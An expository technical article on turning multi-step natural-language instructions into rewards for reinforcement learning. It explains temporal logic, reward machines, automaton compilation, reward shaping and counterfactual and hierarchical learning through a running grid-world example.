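# Rewards for multi-step natural language instructions: temporal logic, reward machines and learned progress tracking

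## What is a temporally extended instruction, and why does an ordinary reward miss it?

A temporally extended instruction is one whose success depends on the order, timing or history of events rather than on one final state. "Go to the living room but avoid the kitchen" is an example, because a robot finishes in the same spot whether it cuts through the kitchen or goes round it. Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) give this command in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, where they imagine an owner worried about scuffs on the kitchen floor. "Put the cup on the table" is not temporally extended, because a photograph taken at the end would show whether the robot obeyed.

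Temporally extended instructions are difficult for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, because that reward usually depends only on the present moment. Some researchers translate the instruction into a formula of temporal logic, or into a small state machine that tracks progress and gives rewards. Others train or prompt a model to judge progress directly from the words and the agent's observations. Both groups face the same difficulty, which is easiest to see in a toy case.

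### States, actions and reward

The standard model of an agent's world is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The world then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a number, the reward r(s, a, s′). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. To learn is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted return

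r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now is worth about 0.82 today.

Under the Markov assumption, the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, however the agent got there. The standard model makes the same assumption about reward, since the reward function r depends on one transition and nothing earlier. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to program this function, so the practical question is what that programmer can express with a function of one transition.

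### One step, three histories

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) give their agents tasks in GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 grid that contains a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. The agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. One of the instructions is to visit a red object, then a blue one and then a green one, and to "always avoid triangles". We will use this instruction as the running example.

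Suppose that the objects happen to lie around an empty cell, call it M. The red circle is to the west of M, the blue circle to the north, the green circle to the east and the blue triangle to the south. The agent starts in the cell north-west of M, from which it can step onto the red circle or the blue one. Consider three paths of five moves:

- Path A: red circle, M, blue circle, M, green circle.
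- Path B: blue circle, M, red circle, M, green circle.
- Path C: red circle, M, blue triangle, M, green circle.

Path A obeys the instruction, path B takes the colours in the wrong order, and path C touches a triangle. All three end with the same transition, in which the agent moves east from M to the green circle. A function r(s, a, s′) must return the same number for all three, so it cannot reward only path A, the one path that should be rewarded. The reward needed here is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history and not only on the current state and action. *DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on combining temporal logic with neural networks, writes such a reward as a function r: (S × A)* → ℝ. The asterisk means "any finite sequence of", so the function's input is everything the agent has seen and done.

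A reward of 1 for standing on anything red, blue or green gives the agent credit for each part of the errand but ignores the order. Worse, in an episode without a fixed end, the agent does best by stepping on and off one circle for ever. At γ = 0.99 this gives a discounted return of about 50, compared with less than 3 for the errand.

A programmer can attach a penalty to the prohibition, because whether the agent is on a triangle depends only on the present. But the agent may still cross a triangle if doing so increases its total reward. Suppose the shortest route to a final reward of 1 takes twenty steps and crosses a triangle at the tenth, while the shortest route that avoids triangles takes twenty-two. The shortcut gains about 0.016 in discounted reward, so if the penalty is 0.01, the agent crosses the triangle. A large enough penalty prevents this, but the right size depends on the layout,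 and the instruction doesn't specify one. Withholding the final reward from an agent that has touched a triangle would again require the reward function to depend on the past.

A policy that depends only on the current cell has the same problem as the reward. On path A, the agent must go north from M the first time and east the second, but such a policy gives each move the same probability both times. It can therefore follow the instruction reliably only if some route never requires two different moves from the same cell.

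Whether a reward is non-Markovian depends on the state description as well as the instruction. Parac and Ardon also give a simulated robot arm the task of opening both a drawer and a window. This takes two steps, but an open drawer stays open, so the final image shows that both are done and a reward on the current state is enough. In GeoGrid, by contrast, a circle looks the same before and after a visit. If visited objects turned yellow, a reward on the current state would be enough for "reach a triangle, then a circle". It would still not be enough for the running example, because an agent that reaches green after red and blue have both turned yellow could have visited them in either order.

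The brute-force solution is to include the whole history in the state. Gopalan and colleagues reject this because the resulting decision problem is intractable. With four possible moves per step, there are about a trillion action sequences of length twenty. But very little of that history matters. In the running example, the state only needs to record whether the agent has done nothing yet, has done red, has done red and then blue, has finished, or has spoiled the attempt. A reward machine, an automaton that also gives a reward on its transitions, stores only this information. To build one, someone must first specify exactly which histories satisfy the instruction.

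### Propositions and traces

An atomic proposition is a named yes-or-no statement about the present moment. GeoGrid has five:

- r: the agent is on a red object.
- g: the agent is on a green object.
- b: the agent is on a blue object.
- c: the agent is on a circle.
- t: the agent is on a triangle.

Several can be true at once, as r and c are on the red circle. Logical connectives combine them into further descriptions. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), which uses a similar grid of coloured shapes, has a task that ends at a blue object that is not a triangle. This is written b ∧ ¬t, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

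The labelling function L: S → 2^P maps each state to the subset of propositions in P that hold there. Five propositions have 32 subsets, of which GeoGrid uses seven: the empty set and one pair for each object. Toro Icarte and colleagues define L on transitions (s, a, s′) instead of single states, which helps when a proposition names an event, such as "the agent has just picked up a ball". In a simulator, a programmer can write L by reading off the agent's coordinates. A robot that relies on a camera has no exact coordinates to read, and its labels can be wrong.

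Apply L at every step of an episode and the result is a trace, the sequence of sets of propositions that hold at each time step. These are the traces of the three paths, with ∅ for the empty set:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | ∅ | {r, c} | ∅ | {b, c} | ∅ | {g, c} |
| Path B | ∅ | {b, c} | ∅ | {r, c} | ∅ | {g, c} |
| Path C | ∅ | {r, c} | ∅ | {b, t} | ∅ | {g, c} |

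The rows match in their last columns, which is another form of the earlier problem. They differ elsewhere, so an instruction can be satisfied by one row and not by the others.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about traces. It extends "and", "or" and "not" with a few operators that refer to other time steps. A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 0.

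| Formula | True at step i when |
|---|---|
| p (a proposition) | p belongs to the set at step i |
| X φ ("next") | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true at step i or at some later step |
| G φ ("always") | φ is true at step i and at every later step |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1 |

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a grammar for robot commands in which only X and U are basic operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, which means "φ never fails".

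Now for the example. A first attempt might be F r ∧ F b ∧ F g, "eventually red, eventually blue and eventually green". It is too weak, because path B satisfies it. To get the order in, one has to nest the operators and work from the last errand backwards:

1. F g: the agent is on green now or later.
2. F(b ∧ F g): at some step the agent is on blue, and from that step on it still reaches green.
3. F(r ∧ F(b ∧ F g)): at some step the agent is on red, and from that step on it still reaches blue and after that green.
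4. G ¬t: at every step the agent is off triangles.

Joining the last two lines gives the formula for the whole instruction:

**F(r ∧ F(b ∧ F g)) ∧ G ¬t**

We can check the formula against the traces. On path A, the agent is on blue at step 3 and reaches green later, so F(b ∧ F g) is true at steps 0 to 3. The agent is on red at step 1, while F(b ∧ F g) is true, so the first half of the formula is true at step 0. No set in the trace contains t, so G ¬t is also true and the trace satisfies the formula. On path B, the agent is on blue only at step 1, so F(b ∧ F g) is true at steps 0 and 1 and false afterward. The agent doesn't reach red until step 3, so the first half of the formula is false. Path C satisfies the first half, since a blue triangle is a blue object, but violates G ¬t because t is true at step 3.

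The order of the symbols matters. G ¬t forbids the agent from ever being on a triangle, while ¬G t requires only that the agent not be on a triangle all the time, so an agent can step on every triangle on the grid and still satisfy it. The mistake is easy to make. In their table of sample commands, Gopalan and colleagues write the formula for avoiding the red room in the second form.

F also counts the present as part of the future. This is harmless in the running example, because no object has two colours. But for "go to a red object, then a triangle", the formula F(r ∧ F t) is true as soon as the agent steps onto the red triangle. A speaker who wants two separate steps needs F(r ∧ X F t). The running example's formula also lets the agent cross the green circle at the outset, provided that it returns to green after red and blue. The English word "then" can be read as allowing or forbidding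 this, so a translator has to choose.

LTL in its original form applies to infinite traces, where G ¬t requires the agent to avoid t forever. Reinforcement learning mostly runs in episodes that end, so many researchers use the finite-trace version, LTLf, for which *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) cites De Giacomo and Vardi (2013). In LTLf, "always" means "at every step until the episode ends", and "eventually" means "before the episode ends".

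### What the instructions contain

Most temporally extended instructions in this literature combine a few basic elements. In the table, y means that the robot is in the yellow room, z that it is in the blue room, d that a dirty dish is in the sink, k that the sink is clean, and s that the robot is at the store. The arrow → means "if … then".

| Ingredient | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Go through the yellow room to the blue room | F(y ∧ F z) |
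| Condition | Watch the sink and clean any dirty dishes | G(d → F k) |
| Prohibition | Always avoid triangles | G ¬t |
| Repetition | Go to the store at least twice | F(s ∧ F(¬s ∧ F s)) |
| Ordering without a fixed sequence | Go to blue at some point, but not before red | F b ∧ (¬b U r) |

An instruction can prohibit something only until a certain event. The command "Avoid the blue room until you go to landmark 1", from *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (2019), becomes ¬blue_room U landmark_1. Because U requires its right-hand side to come true, this formula also obliges the robot to reach the landmark. The English sentence is less definite, since it might only restrict a robot that has other tasks. U can also describe an activity that continues until an event, as in "travel north until the intersection", an example from *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian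 Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications* by Patel, Pavlick and Tellex.

The obvious formula for two visits to the store, F(s ∧ F s), is true after a single visit because F includes the present step. The formula in the table therefore adds ¬s, which requires the robot to leave the store and return. Endless repetition is harder to express, because G F s means that the robot keeps coming back to the store only if the trace is infinite. On a finite trace, the formula is true exactly when the robot is at the store at the last step, whether or not it visited earlier. Parac and Ardon have a task of this kind, in which the agent visits the red, green and blue triangles in an endless cycle, and they score it by the number of rounds the agent completes in an episode.

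A formula saves the most writing when a task restricts the order of events without fixing a single sequence. Another GeoGrid task is to visit all six objects, the red ones before the blue ones and the blue ones before the green. The two objects of each colour may come in either order, so 8 of the 720 possible orders of first visits are allowed. One could list all eight, but it is shorter to require each object once with F and add constraints such as ¬b U (r ∧ c) and ¬b U (r ∧ t), which keep the agent off blue until it has visited both red objects.

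Real commands mix these ingredients. Liu and colleagues open with a request to visit a grocery store at least twice, only after the bank, and never by way of a street under construction. With k now for the bank and f for the street, that is

F(s ∧ F(¬s ∧ F s)) ∧ (¬s U k) ∧ G ¬f.

The steps in an instruction are not always mentioned in the order they must be done. In "Go to the red, go to the blue, but first go to the green", an example from *Task-Oriented Language Grounding for Language Input with Multiple Sub-Goals of Non-Linear Order* (2019), the first step is mentioned last. The formula for this instruction is F(g ∧ F(r ∧ F b)), and a system that takes the colours from left to right gets the order wrong.

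### Where the idea came from

The logic was applied to computer programs before it was applied to robots. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove properties of programs, especially those that run concurrently and are never supposed to halt, such as operating systems. These programs have no final output to check. Pnueli reduced the prevalent notions of correctness to two: invariance, a property that holds throughout, and eventuality, a guarantee that one situation will follow another. The paper expresses these with the operators G and F; X and U were added to the logic later. The requirement that an operating system grant every request is written G(p → F q), the same formula as in the dirty dishes example. The paper also mentions in passing that its general model covers "robot driving programs".

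Reinforcement learning researchers also came to use temporal logic to specify rewards. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed specifying history-dependent rewards in a temporal logic that refers to past events. According to *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), interest in the idea revived in the 2010s, notably through work by Littman, because complex behaviour had proved hard to reward directly. From about 2007, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas translated "structured English", a restricted fragment of English, into LTL to control robots.

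Gopalan and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2018, with a neural network that translated freely worded English commands into a variant of LTL made for Markov decision processes. They also considered translating commands into lists of actions or goal states. A list of actions can express "put down the knife before moving", but it grows with the length of the path and fits only one environment. A goal state is compact and carries over to new environments, but it doesn't constrain the path. A formula has both advantages of a goal state and can also constrain the path, though it makes planning harder. They treated each command as a description of a hidden reward function, the only missing part of the decision process, and used the formula to supply it.

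## How does a temporal formula become a reward?

A whole trace either satisfies a temporal logic formula or does not, but a learning agent needs a numerical reward after every step. A reward machine provides one. After each environment step, the labelling function identifies which propositions are true, and the machine then changes state or keeps its current one and outputs a reward for the agent.

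### A machine for the running example

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine over a set of propositions P as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the state in which every episode starts.
- F is a finite set of terminal states, which end the episode. (This F is a set, not the operator "eventually".)
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F gives the next machine state, from the current one and the set of propositions that are true now.
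- δᵣ gives the reward. In a "simple" reward machine it is a number for each machine state and set of propositions, δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ. In the general version it assigns to each machine state a whole reward function on S × A × S.

The general version is useful when the reward also depends on physical details, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. The simple version is enough for the running example: red, then blue, then green, and never a triangle.

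The machine for this instruction has five states. The agent starts in u₀, moves to u₁ when it visits red, and then to u₂ when it visits blue. It reaches the accepting state u_A when it completes the instruction, and the rejecting state u_R if it touches a triangle. Both of these states are terminal, and only the transition into u_A gives a reward.

| From | Condition on the current propositions | To | Reward |
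|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | r ∧ ¬t | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | b ∧ ¬t | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ | g ∧ ¬t | u_A | 1 |
| u₀, u₁ or u₂ | t | u_R | 0 |
| u₀, u₁ or u₂ | anything else | no change | 0 |

Here are the machine's states on the three paths from before, after it has processed the propositions of each step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A (red, blue, green) | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ | u₂ | u₂ | u_A |
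| Path B (blue, red, green) | u₀ | u₀ | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ | u₁ |
| Path C (red, blue triangle, green) | u₀ | u₁ | u₁ | u_R | – | – |

Path A earns 1 on its last move. Path C ends at step 3 with nothing, so the agent never gets to the green circle. Path B has earned nothing by step 5. The agent's visit to the blue circle in u₀ didn't count, but its visit to the red one did, so it can still earn the 1 by going back to blue and then to green. That takes four more moves, and the reward is correct because the longer trace satisfies the formula.

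### Why the reward is Markovian again

The machine state supplies the information that a single transition lacks. On both paths the agent's last move is east from M to the green circle, but it starts from the pair (M, u₂) on path A and from (M, u₁) on path B. These pairs are different states, so the same move can have a different reward in each.

This works in general. Suppose the environment is in state s, the machine is in state u, and the agent's action a leads to s′. The next machine state is u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward depends on the same quantities. Nothing earlier in the episode enters the calculation. While the episode lasts, the pairs therefore form an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities

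p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy on these pairs earns the same expected discounted return in this product process as in the original environment with the machine attached. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore run on the product, and one that finds optimal policies for ordinary decision processes will also find them here.

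This helps only if the agent knows the machine state. A policy that acts on pairs of cell and machine state can go north in (M, u₁) and east in (M, u₂), as path A requires. GeoGrid has 64 cells and the machine has three non-terminal states, so there are only 192 pairs.

Some instructions need larger machines. Suppose an agent must visit six objects, a circle and a triangle in each of red, blue and green. If any order is allowed, the machine must record which objects the agent has visited, and there are 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. If red must come before blue and blue before green, nine working states are enough, three for each colour. These correspond to having visited neither object of that colour, only the circle or only the triangle.

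### From formula to automaton to machine

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) compiles a reward machine from a formula in two steps, so nobody has to draw the machine by hand. The first step turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has states and transitions like a reward machine but has accepting states instead of rewards. The DFA accepts a finite trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. The second step adds the rewards.

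One way to see where the automaton's states come from is to ask, after each step, what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. At the start this is the whole formula. Once the agent has been on red, the requirement about red is met and drops out, and so on:

| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|
| u₀ | F(r ∧ F(b ∧ F g)) ∧ G ¬t |
| u₁ | F(b ∧ F g) ∧ G ¬t |
| u₂ | F g ∧ G ¬t |
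| u_A | G ¬t |
| u_R | false (nothing can repair the trace) |

These are the five states of the hand-drawn machine. Histories that leave the same requirement to satisfy share a state, so the automaton is finite even though there are infinitely many histories.

For the second step, Camacho and colleagues start from a list of formulas with a reward for each, (r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ). The reward machine runs the formulas' automata in parallel. At each step, it gives the sum of the rewards for the formulas whose automata enter or remain in an accepting state. A designer could, for example, give a reward of 1 for completing the errand and −0.5 for every step on a triangle. The automaton for the order of colours has four states and the one for triangles has two, so the combined machine has at most 4 × 2 = 8 states. In general, the maximum for automata with m₁, …, mₙ states is m₁ × … × mₙ.

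In the worst case, the first step produces a DFA whose number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, although Camacho and colleagues note that existing tools work well in practice. The same procedure works for any language that compiles to a DFA. They list a past-time version of LTL, regular expressions and parts of the robot programming language Golog. They propose the reward machine as a common format for all of these, so that a learning algorithm needs to handle only reward machines, whichever language the designer prefers.

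Even a correct compilation can produce an unhelpful machine. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid world in which an agent can build a bridge either from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed. The formula "eventually have a bridge" compiles to a machine with two states, before and after, which doesn't guide the agent through the steps in between. A designer could instead specify one recipe, such as collecting wood and iron and then going to the factory. That machine has useful intermediate states, but it gives no reward for building a bridge from wood and grass, even where grass is near and iron is far away. An optimal policy for that machine can therefore take more steps than the task requires.

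They address this by using a planner to find every partially ordered plan for the goal, then building one machine that permits all of them. They prove that the best policy for this machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan, and their agents earned more on three tasks. The planner needs a description of what each action produces, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

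### When can "always" pay out?

One half of the running formula, F(r ∧ F(b ∧ F g)), becomes true once the agent has been on red, blue and green in that order, and nothing that happens later can make it false. Logicians call such formulas co-safe, meaning that a finite prefix of the trace, called a good prefix, is enough to prove them true. The other half, G ¬t, is a safe formula. A bad prefix can prove it false, but no finite prefix can prove it true, because the agent could always touch a triangle at the next step.

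On an infinite trace, a machine that gives a reward only once G ¬t is proven would therefore never give one. The finite-trace logic LTLf avoids this by evaluating the formula as if the trace ended now. In the state where only G ¬t remains, ending the episode would satisfy the instruction, so the state is accepting and the machine can give the reward.

A new problem appears if the episode continues after the errand is finished. In the construction of Camacho and colleagues, the machine gives a reward whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula, so the agent would receive another 1 for every further step it stays off the triangles. At a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of these rewards has a discounted total 100 times the first one.

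Camacho and colleagues use a marker called *final*, which is true only at the last step of a trace. In their example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. They add a clause that allows the agent, once it has the coffee, to be in the office only at the last step. A second visit then makes the formula false and earns no reward. Ending the episode at u_A is a simpler solution for the machine in the running example.

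Ending the episode also limits what "always" means, because the ban on crossing triangles applies only until the agent reaches green. That may be what the speaker wants for an errand. But someone who tells a household robot never to enter the nursery probably doesn't mean "until you have finished the dishes", and would need a reward machine that keeps running after the dishes are done.

### Instructions without an end

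Some instructions, such as "Keep patrolling the red, green and blue triangles", have no last step at which to evaluate them. For these, researchers use Büchi automata, which accept an infinite trace if its run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For the patrol, the accepting state could be the one the automaton enters at the end of each round.

A deterministic Büchi automaton cannot represent every LTL formula. A nondeterministic one can, but it allows a choice between several next states, so the trace alone does not determine its state. *PlatoLTL* (2026) and many other recent systems use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which confines these choices to a few special transitions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that a reinforcement learning system can treat the choices as extra actions for the agent.

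The obvious reward, 1 for each completed round from a machine with no terminal states, favors frequent rounds, but the formula requires only that the rounds never stop. Suppose a patrol robot can take a short loop of five steps, with a 5% chance of falling down the stairs each time, or a safe loop of twenty steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expected return is about 9.4 for the short loop and 4.5 for the safe one. The agent therefore takes the short loop, although it is certain to fall eventually and violate the formula.

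No algorithm that directly maximises the probability of satisfying an LTL formula can offer the usual PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for LTL in general. Under such a guarantee, the algorithm produces a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples that can be bounded in advance. Yang, Littman and Carbin showed this limit in 2022, as did Alur and colleagues, as *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The exceptions are formulas that are always settled within a fixed number of steps, such as "be on green within twenty steps".

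The difficulty arises even for a plain "eventually". For example, a robot that must reach a room can either push a jammed door, which opens with an unknown probability p at each push, or take a lift that gets it there half the time and otherwise strands it for good. It should take the lift only if p is zero, because with any p above zero it will get in with probability 1 if it keeps pushing. But after a thousand failed pushes, p could still be one in a million. However many samples an algorithm plans to take, p can be above zero and still too small to detect.

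Knowledge of the environment can restore the guarantee. Suppose the robot knows that any possible event has a probability of at least 1%. After a thousand failed pushes, it can be nearly certain that the door will never open, since a door that opens on 1% of pushes would stay shut that long only about four times in 100,000. Palasamudram and colleagues cite algorithms that use such a lower bound, but a learner in an unknown environment usually doesn't have one.

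A discounted reward avoids the impossibility by changing the objective. It gives γᵏ to an agent that reaches its goal at step k, so events in the distant future hardly count. With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the expected reward is about 0.09 for pushing the door and about 0.5 for taking the lift, so the agent takes the lift, even though pushing is sure to succeed eventually. Alur and colleagues proved that no translation from "reach the goal" to discounted reward, whatever numbers it uses, preserves optimal policies in every environment, or even nearly optimal ones.

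Average reward per step works better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that translating LTL into long-run average reward can preserve optimal policies if a reward machine supplies the reward. It also proves that this isn't possible in general if the reward depends only on the current transition. With a reward machine, an algorithm can learn an optimal policy in the limit, but there is no bound on how long this takes.

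Palasamudram and colleagues reach optimality in the limit without rewards. At stage k, their algorithm guesses that the smallest transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, gathers enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that guess, and tightens its error tolerance to 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess is no higher than the true value, and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest. With probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some finite stage on. But that stage depends on quantities the user doesn't know, so the user can't tell when the algorithm has reached it.

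*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* attributes many researchers' restriction to finite-trace logics to this difficulty. An LTLf formula still compiles to "eventually reach an accepting state", so using LTLf alone does not remove the difficulty. Limiting the length of episodes does, because every formula is then settled by the time the episode ends. However, a machine for endless patrols can then count only the rounds that fit into an episode.

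### Rewards for partial progress

The machine for the running example pays nothing until the agent has finished the whole errand, and an agent that explores at random may rarely get that far. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards on the way. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping does not change which policies are optimal. It assigns a potential Φ to every state and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

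to the reward of each transition. Terminal states must have potential 0.

The machine itself can supply the potentials. Parac and Ardon compute a value for each machine state by treating the machine as a small decision process in which every arrow is a single action:

v(u) = max γ_RM (r + v(u′)),

where the maximum is over the arrows out of u, and r is the reward on the arrow to u′. They use a machine discount γ_RM of 0.9. The last arrow of the running example pays 1, so v(u₂) = 0.9. One arrow earlier, v(u₁) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and v(u₀) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. With these values as potentials and an environment discount of 0.99, the agent receives the following:

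| Event | Shaping term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach red (u₀ to u₁) | 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.729 | +0.0729 |
| Reach blue (u₁ to u₂) | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 | +0.081 |
| Reach green (u₂ to u_A) | 0 − 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 |
| Stay in u₁ for one step | 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.0081 |
| Touch a triangle in u₁ | 0 − 0.81 | −0.81 |

The agent now receives a bonus for reaching each colour and a small penalty whenever it makes no progress. The bonuses exist because the two discounts differ. If both were 0.9, the term for reaching red would be 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. Parac and Ardon choose a lower discount for the machine because the agent usually needs many steps to follow one arrow.

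Shaping can speed up learning, but it can't make a prohibition stricter, even with a shaping reward of −0.81 for touching a triangle. Over a whole episode the shaping terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, so every episode that ends in a terminal state has a discounted shaping total of exactly −0.729. On path C, the agent gains 0.0729 for red, then loses a little on the next step and 0.81 at the triangle, which comes to −0.729 after discounting. An agent that stays in u₀ for ever loses 0.00729 per step, which also adds up to −0.729 after discounting. Touching a triangle is therefore exactly as bad as doing nothing, as it was before shaping, when both earned 0.

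Toro Icarte and colleagues use the opposite sign, with Φ = −v and a discount of 0.9 throughout. In their version of the coffee task, the agent receives 0.09 for every step before it has the coffee and 0.1 for every step afterwards. Breaking a decoration ends the episode and gives a reward of 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1.0 after. The optimal policy is unchanged here too, because an agent that continues the episode receives at least as much reward over time. Early in training, though, the agent gets an immediate reward for breaking decorations, which it should learn to avoid.

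Shaping has had mixed results. Camacho and colleagues, who use the negative sign, found that shaping improved learning in two grid worlds but not in a continuous world where the agent used a neural network. Toro Icarte and colleagues found much the same. Parac and Ardon, who use the positive sign, found that shaping sped up learning on GeoGrid with a neural network that takes images as input. The sign may partly explain the difference, but the environments and learning algorithms also differ, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of the sign.

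### Learning for every machine state at once

An agent that knows the machine can also learn more from each step. The following methods build on Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair (s, u). After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each step normally corrects only one estimate. For example, if the agent is at M in state u₀ and moves north to the blue circle, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent learns only that reaching blue doesn't help yet.

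But the same move would have advanced the machine from u₁ to u₂. The agent can work this out without trying it, because it can look up δᵤ and δᵣ for every machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM), which generates one experience per machine state after every action. Each experience contains the next machine state and the reward that would have followed if the machine had been in that state. The agent therefore learns how to reach blue before it has ever reached red. The movement from s to s′ in each experience really happened, and with tabular Q-learning CRM still converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. CRM requires an "off-policy" algorithm, one that can learn from experience its current policy did not produce.

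In their second method, *hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM), the agent learns a separate policy, called an option, for each arrow in the machine. Each option learns only to trigger its arrow, and a higher-level policy picks which option to follow next. In the coffee task, one option gets the coffee and another goes to the office. The agent trains all the options at once from the same experience.

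HRM is short-sighted because each option does not account for what comes after it. Suppose the instruction is "red, then blue" and there are two red objects. One is two steps from the agent and ten steps from blue. The other is four steps from the agent and one step from blue. The option for red goes to the nearer object, so the agent takes twelve steps, while the best route takes five.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared both methods with plain learning on the product state. The baseline agent also knew the current machine state, so the comparison measures the benefit of reusing experience and dividing up the task, not of memory.

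- In the office grid, agents learned four tasks in turn, over 60 independent trials. CRM soon solved all four optimally. HRM was faster at first but settled on slower routes.
- In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten crafting tasks on ten random maps, the baseline fell much further behind, because rewards were rarer.
- In a continuous world of moving coloured balls, the agent had to touch balls in given orders. CRM again did best, and HRM again started faster and finished lower.
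- A simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With CRM it completed about nine laps and with HRM about six. The baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

HRM's weakness is clear with the cheetah, where its option for reaching a point runs at full speed, overshoots and has to brake, while the CRM agent slows down before it arrives. The researchers designed a second task to show the opposite case. The robot had to run straight through a series of points to a distant finish, so aiming only for the next point had no disadvantage. HRM reached the finish in under 90 steps, whereas CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable. CRM helped little because an agent that has not yet reached the later points has no experience to reuse for them.

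Both methods need more computation per step than the baseline, and the amount grows with the size of the machine, because CRM updates one estimate for every machine state and HRM updates one for every arrow. Both also assume the labels are correct, and correct labels are easy to get in a simulator but much harder to get from a camera. The learned policy works only for the tasks it was trained on, and a policy that can follow new formulas needs additional components.

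### A rejecting state does not make a prohibition absolute

The formula G ¬t ("always avoid triangles") forbids triangles unconditionally, but the reward only discourages them. An agent that enters u_R loses only the reward it might otherwise have earned, so it will risk entering u_R if the odds are good enough.

Suppose that the floor is slippery, and that a route of ten steps to the final green object passes close to a triangle. The agent has a 10% chance of sliding onto it. Another route is perfectly safe but takes thirty steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two are worth

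- short route: 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81
- safe route: 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the optimal policy takes the short route and breaks the prohibition in one episode out of ten. With these lengths, it would accept a risk of up to 18%.

Without discounting, the safe route would have the higher expected reward, 1 compared with 0.9, but discounting is only part of the problem. Suppose the safe route is so long that the robot's battery fails 15% of the time. The agent then succeeds 85% of the time on the safe route and 90% on the risky one. A policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula takes the risky route, because the formula is equally false whether the robot touches a triangle or runs out of power. Most people who say "never" would regard touching a triangle as worse. Success rates don't distinguish between these failures either. Parac and Ardon's agents succeeded in 95% of episodes on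 the running example, even with perfectly correct labels, but each failure may be a touched triangle or an unfinished errand.

The simplest remedy is a penalty for entering u_R. In the slippery example, if the slide happens about halfway along, a penalty of 0.8 is enough to make the safe route better. If the risk were 1% instead of 10%, the penalty would have to be above 16, and at 0.1% it would have to be above 170. No fixed penalty is large enough to exclude every small risk. A very large penalty can also make it best for the agent not to set out at all, as a penalty of 16 does if every route carries a 10% risk.

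A designer can also keep the prohibition out of the reward. In a constrained decision process, the agent maximises reward subject to a separate limit on an expected cost. If touching a triangle has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.01 rules out the short route, however high its reward. The designer chooses an acceptable probability of violation, which is easier to reason about than a penalty that depends on the layout. The limit applies to the average over episodes, though, and the agent may exceed it many times while learning.

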